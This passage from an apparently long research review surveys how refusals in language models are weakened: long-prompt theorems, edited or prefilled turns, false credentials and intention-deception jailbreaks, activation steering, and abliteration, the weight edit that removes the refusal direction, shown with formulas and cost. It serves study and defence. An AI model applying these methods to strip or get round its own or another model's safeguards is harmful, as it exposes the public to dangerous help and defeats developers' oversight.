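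Markers still have some influence. In the plugin experiments, the instruction to write code worked much better as a forged system message than as a user message. But a provider controls only the markers, not the style of a message, so verifying which turns are genuine would not stop users from imitating the model's reasoning in their own turns.

### A theorem about long prompts

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, better training cannot make a model refuse in every context, because a long enough prompt can make any behaviour likely if its probability starts above zero.

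They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one badly behaved (P₋) and one well behaved (P₊):

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and it must be above zero. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 to +1 on the behaviour in question. The theorem also needs two conditions:

- **The bad component stays bad.** Whatever the prompt, its average score is at most γ, a negative number.
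- **The components stay distinguishable.** However long a text drawn from P₋ becomes, its next sentence still favours P₋ over P₊. On average, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities exceeds some fixed β above zero.

Then for any small ε above zero there is a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

sentences after which the average score of the model's next sentence falls below γ + ε. The model then behaves almost as badly as its bad component, however small α was at the start.

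The result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds that the text comes from the bad component:

odds after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

Suppose the odds of the bad component against the good one start at one in a million, and each sentence of the prompt is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable under the bad component as under the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds by e. After 14 sentences the odds have grown by a factor of about 1.2 million and are slightly better than even. After 19 sentences they are about 180 to 1. If training made the bad component a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need only about seven more sentences to reach the same odds.

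Wolf and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B Chat. Since nobody can extract the components from a real model, they fine-tuned a copy to express a disagreeable personality and prompted the original model with the copy's text. From their fitted values, they estimated a turning point at about three sentences, close to where the model's behaviour actually changed.

A further theorem, which needs stronger assumptions, shows why it matters who writes the model's turns. In an ordinary conversation, an aligned model's early replies mostly come from the good component, and each one shifts the odds back towards it, so the attacker has to offset everything the model has written. With the values estimated for Llama 2, this takes roughly 1.5 extra sentences for each sentence the model writes. A deployer who edits the transcript can delete the model's refusals and insert replies that shift the odds the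 other way. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour also lengthens the attack in proportion to the prompt's length, but the deployer usually writes that prompt too.

The theorem does not prove that every real model has this weakness. Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the split has to meet both conditions, and nobody has shown that real models can be split this way. A small chance of one harmful sentence is not enough, because the theorem requires a component that keeps behaving badly after any prompt. If the components become harder to tell apart as the text grows, the required length may increase much faster than the formula implies.

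The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so it does not imply that the model can write a long, correct set of instructions. It does not account for outside safeguards that might block the prompt or the answer. The experiments tested expressions of personality and political opinion, which are far easier to produce than technical help with a weapon. Still, a developer who promised refusal in every possible context would have to explain why the theorem's assumptions fail for its model.

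### Whether models notice edited turns

A model that recognised edited turns could disregard them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on trivial preferences, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters. Harmful examples would have made the results harder to interpret, because a model may reject a harmful turn for its content without recognising that it was edited.

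The team wrote about 1,500 such questions and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier turn. They measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and resistance by checking whether its final answer departed from the inserted position.

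Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the insertions in its reasoning and 35% of the insertions at the start of its answer, but only 9% of the invented earlier turns. It never flagged its own unaltered text. Four of the eight models, including the open models Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost nothing.

Detection depended heavily on how the researchers asked. Balanced accuracy averages a model's accuracy on edited and unedited conversations, so guessing scores 50%. By this measure, Opus 4.5 scored near chance on invented earlier turns when it had to answer immediately, and about 70% when it could reason first or had read a description of how such edits work. Models rarely mention edits unprompted. In a separate test that asked 14 models only to continue a conversation, just Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever remarked on the replaced turns.

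Detecting an edit and resisting it are largely separate abilities. When Opus 4.5 read an invented earlier turn, it returned to its own preference without flagging the edit in 28% of cases, and flagged the edit but followed it in 4%. When the insertion was at the start of its answer, it resisted without flagging the edit in 12% of cases, and flagged the edit but followed it in 28%. When another model reworded the insertion, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, but resistance barely changed. Resistance depended mostly on whether the insertion went against the model's usual preference.

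Resistance matters more for refusals, and it was much higher when the team repeated the experiment with serious questions about ethics and an AI's own conduct, such as whether it would seek power. Opus 4.5 resisted 87% of the insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49% for the trivial questions, but its balanced accuracy at detecting them fell to 53%. It treated the inserted text as its own mistake or objected to the question, and almost never disowned the text. A model can therefore hold its position without recognising that text was inserted, so a developer who wants to know whether refusals survive editing has to measure that directly.

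Detecting inserted text also relies on cues that an editor can remove. When the researchers used five of Opus 4.5's own answers as a style guide for the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. A deployer with access to the model can collect as many such answers as it likes. In one set of agent transcripts, Opus 4.5 based its verdicts partly on hidden formatting tags that the test software had added to another model's messages, and its answers changed once the researchers removed the tags. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly every turn in a set of programming transcripts, including most of its own successful work.

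When the system prompt warned Opus 4.5 about possible insertions, the model's resistance to them rose by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on where the insertion was. The warning also made the model depart from a genuine earlier turn in 12% of cases, up from 1%. A malicious deployer with its own copy of the model would leave the warning out.

Models also react to their own text when nobody asks them about it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few next tokens. In chat models, entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had generated than on other text. When five large models each read all five models' answers to the same 20 prompts, each had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters. It was essentially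 absent in base models, so it seems to come from later training.

Part of the effect comes from an internal signal that tracks how surprising each incoming token is, given the model's own predictions. Chat models can also report that someone has prefilled their answer, but through a different mechanism that operates only when the question comes up. This fits the gap that Wang and colleagues found between flagging an edit and resisting it. A signal based on surprise is a weak safeguard against text that closely resembles the model's own writing, because such text causes little surprise, and a deployer can get it from the model itself.

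### False credentials and hidden purposes

Even a model that detected every forged turn and refused every request it could recognise as harmful could not check facts outside the conversation. A toxicologist and a poisoner who claims to be one can send the same text. The model's probabilities depend only on its context x, so P(refusal | x) is the same for both, however much refusal training the model has had.

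Training can only set one policy for everyone who sends the same text. If 10 of every 1,000 senders intend harm, answering helps all 10, and refusing turns away 990 honest people. Refusing is therefore better only if helping one malicious sender does more than 99 times as much harm as helping one honest sender does good. For weapons that could kill thousands, the harm is so large that a developer can have the model refuse regardless of the sender's credentials, so a false credential doesn't help. In much of medicine, chemistry and computer security, the harm is not large enough to justify that, and a believable story can determine whether the model answers.

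The sender does not even have to lie, because a request can look harmless when the context leaves out the fact that would change the answer. Someone who asks for a polite email telling customers to confirm their account details may run a bank's support desk or may be committing fraud. Someone who wants help finding a relative's new address may not mention the court order that forbids contact.

Attackers can also automate the pretence. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (2026) describes an attack in which a model poses as a professional with a legitimate reason to ask. The attacking model keeps up that identity over several turns and bases each question on the target's previous answer.

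When a model can act through tools, a false claim can lead directly to an action. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop assistant with 33 tools and a written policy. Simulated customers, who could not see the policy, tried to make the assistant break it, for example by emailing a refund as a gift card to an outside address without the required approval. They claimed authority, cited approvals from earlier staff or pleaded urgency, and changed tactics when the assistant resisted. Averaged over six models, the failure rate was 17.5% higher under these attacks than under four existing attack methods. It rose by another 17% when the customer first completed an unrelated, honest errand in the same conversation. Two defences lowered it by only 8% to 9%.

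The failure rate also counts cases in which the assistant resisted the false story but then failed to carry out a legitimate request, so it overstates how often the lies worked. But the assistant had help that a chat model usually lacks. Its policy explicitly banned every action the attackers wanted, and it could look up records in the shop's database, whereas a chat model usually has no register to check when a user says "I am a doctor."

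Verifying the conversation history does not solve this problem. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested a check that compares stored history with its original form. It caught all 126 alterations for each model they tested, with no false alarms. But the check shows only that the text hasn't changed since it was stored, so an accurate record of a user's lie passes. When the researchers spread a false premise over several fragments that each looked harmless, none of their checks raised an alarm.

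A developer can therefore promise refusal only for requests that look harmful in the context the model receives. Evidence of the real purpose has to come from outside that context, such as from identity checks or the account's other requests.

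## Steering the model's internal activations

Prefill and transcript editing change the text in a model's context. In activation steering, the deployer instead adds a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations while it runs. People use steering to make a model more truthful, less flattering or better at keeping to a format, because it takes far fewer resources than further training. Steering can also weaken refusals as an unintended side effect, which several studies from 2026 measured.

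### How steering works

A steering vector usually comes from contrasting examples. To build one for flattery, a researcher collects questions that each have a flattering and a plain answer. The model reads every question twice, once with each answer, and software records the activations at one layer, at the token where the two versions differ. The vector is the average difference:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ [ h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − h(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻) ]

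Here h is the activation, q is a question, a⁺ is the answer that shows the trait, and a⁻ is the one that doesn't. Whatever the two activations have in common cancels out, leaving mostly the effect of the trait.

When the model later handles a real request, software adds a scaled copy of the vector at the same layer:

h′ = h + m × v

The multiplier m sets the strength, and a negative m pushes the model away from the trait. Later layers calculate from h′ instead of h, so the change affects the next-token probabilities. The weights don't change, so the model returns to normal when the software stops adding the vector. Steering requires access to the running computation, which customers of a hosted API lack unless the provider offers steering as a feature.

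### The 2026 safety audit

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They steered each one towards traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as openness, self-awareness and short-sightedness about rewards. They sent the steered models harmful requests, first in plain form and then with two simple, well-known attack wordings, and had another model judge the answers.

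In the most striking case, steering Qwen 14B towards self-awareness raised its rate of harmful answers from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. Steering usually had a smaller effect on plain requests, moving the rate by less than 15 percentage points. For Qwen 14B, the average shift on plain requests, over all traits and strengths, was 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points under one attack wording and 20.6 under the other. A deployer who tests a steered model only on plain harmful requests will miss most of the damage.

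Some vectors made models safer. Across all the tests, the largest decrease in attack success was 50 points, and the largest increase was 57. Steering towards flattery generally raised the rate, as one might expect, but steering towards cooperation with other AI systems lowered it. A vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also lowered it, but made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A trait's name therefore doesn't reliably predict how steering towards it will affect safety. Scores on two general knowledge tests typically changed by less than five points, so checks of usefulness would not reveal a loss of safety either.

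### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the refusal direction, which researchers calculate by comparing a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Let r be a vector of length 1 along this direction. Steering moves every activation along it by

m × (v · r) = m × ‖v‖ × cos θ

where ‖v‖ is the length of the steering vector and θ is the angle between the two vectors. A vector at right angles to r causes no shift. One that points partly against r moves all activations away from refusal, including those for harmful requests.

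This also suggests why steering helps weak attacks so much. Suppose a harmful request normally lies 5 units beyond the point where a model starts to refuse, and a simple attack and steering each move it back by 3. The model still refuses if only one is used, but together they move the request back by 6, so the attack succeeds.

The measurements fit this explanation. In every model except the smallest, cos θ accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how strongly different vectors affected the success rate of one of the two attacks. The larger Qwen models were also more sensitive to the overlap.

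To test whether the overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues removed it from each vector before steering:

v′ = v − (v · r) r

With the new vector, the shifts in attack success typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B under the same attack, the average shift fell from 20.6 points to 17.4. The overlap is therefore a good warning sign, but it accounts for only part of the harm. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because refusal may depend on several directions, and later layers may recreate the removed part.

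### Vectors built from harmless examples

A company is more likely to steer a model for convenience than for self-awareness. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used only harmless instructions to build two steering vectors that a business might well want. One reduces needless refusals, and the other makes a model answer in JSON, a structured data format.

Both vectors worked as intended, but they also made the models give harmful answers more often. The compliance vector cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0% but raised its rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's share of correctly formatted answers from 61% to 74%, and its rate of harmful answers from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also strengthened an automated attack that keeps rewording a request until the model complies. Against Llama-2-7B, the attack's success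 rate rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 89% with the JSON vector.

Xiong and colleagues propose shallow alignment as the explanation. They compared the steered and unsteered models' predictions token by token and found the largest differences in the first few tokens of the answer. Steering makes a compliant or JSON-style opening more likely, and the model then continues from it much as it would after a prefill.

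Unlike prefill, steering can also change the activations at the request itself. In a two-dimensional map of the activations by Xiong and colleagues, about 60% of the steered harmful requests fell on the harmless side of the boundary. This figure is rough because such maps distort distances, but a monitor that uses these activations to detect harmful requests may need recalibrating for a steered model.

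### Separating the damage from the benefit

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci showed that the useful and damaging parts of a vector are largely separable, so a deployer may not have to choose between them. They used optimisation to search for the direction whose removal from the vector best restores refusals, while requiring that the vector keep its intended effect and that refusals of harmless requests not rise.

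The experiments tested three models with three traits under seven conditions: plain requests and six kinds of attack. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of trait and condition in brackets.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
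| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Corrected by the search | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

With the corrected vectors, both Qwen models were safer on average than with no steering. The vectors kept between 88% and 113% of their original effect on the trait, depending on the model. They also held up against three types of attack that the search had not used. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by up to about four points compared with the original vectors.

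The separation depends on the constraints. When Li and Kasneci dropped both in one test, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the intended effect disappeared. The evidence also covers only models of up to 14 billion parameters, and a deployer has to repeat the search for each new vector.

### Vectors that spread misbehaviour

Some steering vectors cause broader misbehavior than an accidental weakening of refusals. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) reproduced this effect without changing the attacked model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code and ran both versions on the same prompts. They then used the average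 difference between the two models' activations as a steering vector, which they added to the original model.

Without the vector, Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers to two standard collections of harmful requests. With it, the model gave such answers to 23% of one collection and 35% of the other. Qwen2.5-32B's rates rose from 2% to 58% and from 4% to 62%. The rate rose in all six models tested, and each steered model answered more harmful requests than its own fine-tuned copy. Vectors from copies trained on secure code caused no comparable rise, so the damage depends on what the vector encodes. Because every prompt in both collections asks for harmful help, these results are better evidence of how widely refusal fails than of harmful conduct that nobody asked for.

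The results also show that a test can find few harmful answers because steering has made the model useless, rather than because the model is safe. As Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37.4% and then fell to 0%. At the highest strength, only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

A careless deployer could run into this problem by using a vector that someone else made. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the problem, because they would still match the developer's release. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend testing the steered system as deployed.

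### Whether models notice interference

A model that noticed the interference might be able to refuse or raise an alarm. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could notice it. Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, in some trials injected a vector for a concept such as dust or secrecy, and asked whether the model detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

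Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at greater strength. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness. A deployer who steers a model would have no reason to explain the steering to it.

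Later studies found ways to make models detect injected vectors more often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examined the effect of removing the refusal direction. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, gave a model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report injected vectors.

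| Study | Model and change | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 10.8% → 63.8% | 0% → 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, given the document | 0.3% → 39.9% | Up 0.6 points |
| Rivera and Africa | Qwen 2.5 32B, trained to detect | 7.9% → 95.5% | 0% after training |

The first result suggests that refusal training reduces detection, possibly because it teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the refusal direction to improve detection offers little protection, since doing so also removes most of the model's refusals.

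Researchers dispute what these reports mean. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but its activations were left unchanged. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported one in these trials too. They still failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart when they could choose between a strange prompt, an injection and neither. They may be detecting only that something is odd. A model that refused whenever it detected something odd would also turn away honest users with unusual prompts.

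Answers to yes-or-no questions can also be misleading, because changing the activations may make a model more inclined to say yes to anything. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to check for this and found no such shift, but *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) cites evidence that a shift towards yes explains part of the effect in other experiments.

The most negative result comes from *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), which tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. The models' reports of interference scored 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination. Yet a simple probe reading the same activations detected the interference with 96% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. The models were smaller than those in the more positive studies, and Ferrara altered several kinds of internal component,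 so Ferrara's results do not flatly contradict those studies. But they do suggest that whoever runs the model should use software to detect steering instead of asking the model.

Even reliable detection does not lead to resistance. Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering, then steered them towards wrong answers to factual questions. The steering's success rate was 4 to 25 percentage points higher than before the training, partly because strong steering made the untrained models produce nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also directly weakened refusals. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before the training, and steering it towards compliance worked better than before at every strength tested.

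### What a developer can offer

A developer can do a lot for a careless deployer by supplying vectors already corrected with a method like Li and Kasneci's, and safety tests for any others. Xiong and colleagues advise running such tests with and without steering, and again whenever the vector, layer or strength changes. The audit's results show that the tests should include simple attacks and requests that only sound harmful. Cao and colleagues' results show that the tests should also cover several strengths and check that the answers make sense. The developer can then promise default behaviour for the combinations of model, vector and strength that passed.

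None of this restrains a malicious deployer, who can keep the uncorrected vector or build one specifically to suppress refusal. Rivera and Africa needed only 50 pairs of prompts to compute a vector for compliance with harmful requests. A list of forbidden vectors would not help, since earlier work cited by Cao and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. Training the model to detect steering would not help either, because Rivera and Africa's detector missed nearly all vectors whose direction differed enough from those it was trained on. A deployer with its own copy of the model can keep trying vectors until one works.

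## Removing the refusal direction from the weights

Steering software has to change the activations every time the model runs. A deployer who holds the weights can make a similar change to them once, then run the saved model with ordinary software. The best-known edit of this kind removes the refusal direction. Researchers call the removal directional ablation, and the weight edit is popularly called abliteration.

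### The original finding

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just before the answer began. For each layer and token position they calculated

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

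The researchers then chose the vector that did best on a separate set of requests. Removing it had to prevent refusals, adding it had to cause them, and the model's other behaviour had to stay much the same.

Adding the chosen vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for the benefits of yoga, declined because yoga could be dangerous. With the vector removed at every layer and token, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests gave unsafe answers. These results show that the direction is enough to cause refusal and that refusal depends on it. Arditi and colleagues named it the refusal direction because of this effect, but note that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger.

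### From activations to weights

Let r now have length 1. Directional ablation does to every activation x what Li and colleagues did to their steering vectors, and subtracts the part along r:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

Suppose an activation x has two numbers, (3, 2), and the refusal direction r is (1, 0). Then r · x = 3, and x′ = (3, 2) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 2). The second number, which carries other information, stays the same. An activation of (7, 2) would also become (0, 2), whereas steering subtracts the same amount from every activation.

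The edit builds this step into the weights. Each component of a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds the result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. The editor replaces every matrix that writes to this total with

W′ = (I − r rᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In the example, I − r rᵀ turns the first row of W into zeros and keeps the second. If W turned some input into (3, 2), W′ turns the same input into (0, 2). Once no component can add anything along r, the total never contains that direction, so the edited model behaves exactly as the original does under ablation at run time. The method requires no further training and no examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5 of computing.

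The weight edit is permanent and applies to every request, whereas an attack through the prompt has to accompany each request and may work for one and fail for the next. Because the edit works even on requests in plain words, the context contains nothing unusual for a filter to detect. Once one person has made the edit, anyone with the resulting file can run the edited model without knowing how the edit works. Both kinds of attack can act on the same mechanism. In one small model, Arditi and colleagues found that adding a nonsensical string to harmful requests reduced activity along the refusal direction to about its level for harmless ones.

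The edit's success depended partly on the system prompt. On 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, the edited Qwen models gave harmful answers to 78–84%, compared with 7–10% before the edit. Edited Llama 2 models gave harmful answers to 4–23% with their default system prompt and 61–80% without it. The default prompt offers little protection in practice, because anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the prompt.

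### One direction, a cone or a spread-out mechanism

Researchers disagree about how models represent refusal. Some think one direction controls it, some think several do, and others think it is spread across many components in a way that no small set of directions captures.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, made the case for several. Instead of comparing averages, they used optimisation to search for directions that control refusal when added or removed. They found whole cones of them. A cone here consists of every mixture

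λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b vectors are at right angles to one another. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

Removing one direction can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles, because those layers compute from the altered activations. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this effect, so they searched for directions that could each be removed without affecting the others anywhere in the model, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the ordinary average-difference direction.

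Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with another method in *SOM Directions are Better than One*. They summarised the activations for 4,000 harmful requests as 16 representative points, then subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from each to get 16 related directions. An automated search picked the two to seven directions that worked best when removed together. They report that this suppressed refusal more effectively than removing one direction. But the search tried at least 128 combinations, so some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

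Even if several directions control refusal, an attacker may not have to remove them all. Suppose a model refuses when the activations along two directions add up to more than 4, and a harmful request produces 3 along each. The sum is 6, so the model refuses, but removing either direction leaves 3, and the model answers. If the threshold were 2, the attacker would have to remove both. The cones mostly resemble the first case, since removing a single direction from the cone can suppress refusal. But in Gemma 2 2B, removing four directions works better than removing one, which suggests some redundancy, as in the second case.

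Two studies from 2026 support this distinction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing hate speech, professional advice or requests with missing information. The directions differed clearly, and some were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal.

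The results depended more on which direction the researchers removed. Removing a direction calculated from one category of requests reversed at most 14% of refusals in Gemma 2 9B, at most 39% in Llama 3 8B, and from 1% to 74% in Qwen 7B, depending on the category. Removing a single direction calculated from all 11 categories reversed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 87% in Qwen. Removing one direction can therefore reverse most refusals if the requests used to calculate it are varied enough.

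Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) removed one, two, three or five directions at a time from two small models in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Removing one direction was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests, and removing more added little. Different ways of calculating that direction gave different vectors that worked about equally well. But when the system prompt told the model to refuse all requests, including harmless ones, removing five directions barely affected refusals in Llama 3.1 8B and made Qwen2.5 3B incoherent. This exception matters little for misuse, because a deployer who wants answers will not tell the model to refuse everything.

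The third view, that refusal is spread across many components, has less direct evidence. It fits the finding that later layers can partly compensate when researchers remove a component, and it has inspired edits that don't rely on a refusal direction.

If one direction controls refusal, a developer could defend against its removal by training the model to keep refusing without it, or by making it hard to find. But Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *INSEP* that an attacker can recalculate the direction from other requests, another layer or another token. If several directions can each produce refusal, the defence has to cover all of them. Brugere and colleagues cite a defence that withstood the removal of one direction but failed against Piras and colleagues' method. If refusal is spread out, removing directions should achieve little, but a developer would still have to test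 the model against edits that change many components at once.

### Are newer models harder to edit?

The developer of one such edit reported that removing directions works well on older models but increasingly fails on the latest ones. Young tested this claim in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (November 2026) by comparing five pairs of open models, each with an older and a newer model released 9 to 23 months apart. In four pairs, each model had 22 to 32 billion parameters. The fifth paired a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a newer 4-billion-parameter one.

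Young edited every model with the optimisation-based method behind the claim and three direction-based methods, and used a fourth direction-based method on the small pair. The optimisation-based method adjusts each chosen matrix so that its outputs for harmful requests come to resemble its outputs for harmless ones, while keeping the outputs for harmless requests about the same. It does not calculate a refusal direction. Each method had 100 trials per model and a limit on how far it could shift the model's first-token predictions for harmless requests. WildGuard, an automatic judge, then counted how many of 972 harmful prompts the edited model still refused. None of these prompts had been used in the search.

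Changes in the table are in percentage points, and a positive change means the newer model refused more than the older one. The direction-based column averages the methods. The last column gives the lowest refusal rate that any of Young's main edits left in the newer model.

| Older → newer model | Change, unedited | Change, direction-based | Change, optimisation-based | Lowest rate, newer model |
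|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B → Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 | 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B → Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B → Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 | 10.8% |
| Mistral Small 2409 → 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 | 18.0% |

Newer releases were not always harder to edit. From the older release to the newer one, the change in refusal rate after editing ranged from −1 to +37 points for direction-based edits and from −26 to +34 for the optimisation-based edit. The OLMo pair fits the developer's claim best. Its two releases refused about equally often before editing, but the newer one kept far more of its refusals when Young removed directions, though not when Young used the optimisation-based method. In the two Qwen pairs, the increase after direction-based edits was about as large as the difference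 before any edit, so it may reflect the newer releases' higher starting refusal rate rather than greater resistance to editing.

The choice of method could determine whether a model appeared resistant. After the simplest direction-based edit, Gemma-4-31B refused 90.1% of the prompts, compared with 89.3% before editing. The optimisation-based edit reduced its refusal rate to 0.6%. A developer who tested only the first edit would have concluded that the model was highly resistant to having its refusals removed.

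The choice of prompts also mattered. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma model refused more often overall than the older one, but only because of 200 malicious-code prompts that Young had compiled, on which its refusal rate was 49 points higher. On the public collections, its rate was 7 points lower.

Some of the resistance comes from the models' design rather than their safety training. The Gemma and OLMo models rescale each component's output before adding it to the running total, which can bring back part of the removed direction. For example, if r points along (1, 1), the output (1, −1) has no part along r, but doubling the first number gives (2, −1), which does. When Young corrected one of the edits for this, refusals fell by a further 3 to 20 points across the four models. The OLMo pair still showed a large increase.

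These comparisons are uncertain because Young ran each method only once on each of the eight larger models, and the search involves chance. A second run on the small pair changed the refusal rate by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2. In that run, the 14-point increase after the optimisation-based edit fell to zero. Young estimated the run-to-run variation in two ways, and only the OLMo increase after direction-based edits exceeded both estimates. All the refusal rates also depend on automatic judges, which nobody had checked against human ratings of edited models' answers.

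An attacker could do better than the last column of the table shows. Other people had already published edited versions of some of the same models, and Young ran these through the same test. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 10.8%. Both had average scores on ability tests within a point of the original models' scores.

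### Measuring what an edit achieved

Many editing tools count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as an apology. A model can stop using these phrases and still give an evasive, wrong or meaningless answer. Arditi and colleagues therefore also used a second model to classify whether each answer was unsafe.

Young compared phrase counts with the judge's verdicts on the same answers. Over the first 100 tokens, the two measures agreed on average, but they differed by a mean of 7 points for individual models, in both directions. Over whole answers, phrase counts gave a refusal rate 8.4 points higher, mainly because warnings and disclaimers often appear late in long answers that the judge counted as compliant. Without human ratings, we can't tell which measure was more accurate.

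An answer that isn't a refusal may still be harmless. When WildGuard did not count a larger edited model's answer as a refusal, a second classifier rated it harmful 75.1% of the time. A model that complies may also give answers that are of little use. Young cites a study in which removing one direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10% to 47%, but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

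Edits can also break the model. Directional ablation sets the activation along r to zero, but harmless requests normally have a nonzero activation there. If harmless requests average 2 along r and harmful ones average 5, ablation moves both to 0, which disturbs ordinary text too. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) studied this problem by ablating only at the last layer, while the model runs. Llama-3.2-3B still opened 86% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and Gemma-2-9B repeated itself on half of its prompts. Dang and Ngo then removed the part of the direction that it shared with harmless text in general. Repetition in Gemma-2-9B fell to 1%, and the attack success rate on Llama-3.2-3B rose from 10% to 57%. An edit that fails at first may therefore succeed after a small correction.

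Safety judges can be badly wrong about broken text. Dang and Ngo found that two standard judges scored repetitive output in opposite directions, which could create an apparent 46-point effect where none existed. Brugere and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests of defences and of strong steering, where a broken model can be mistaken for a safe one.

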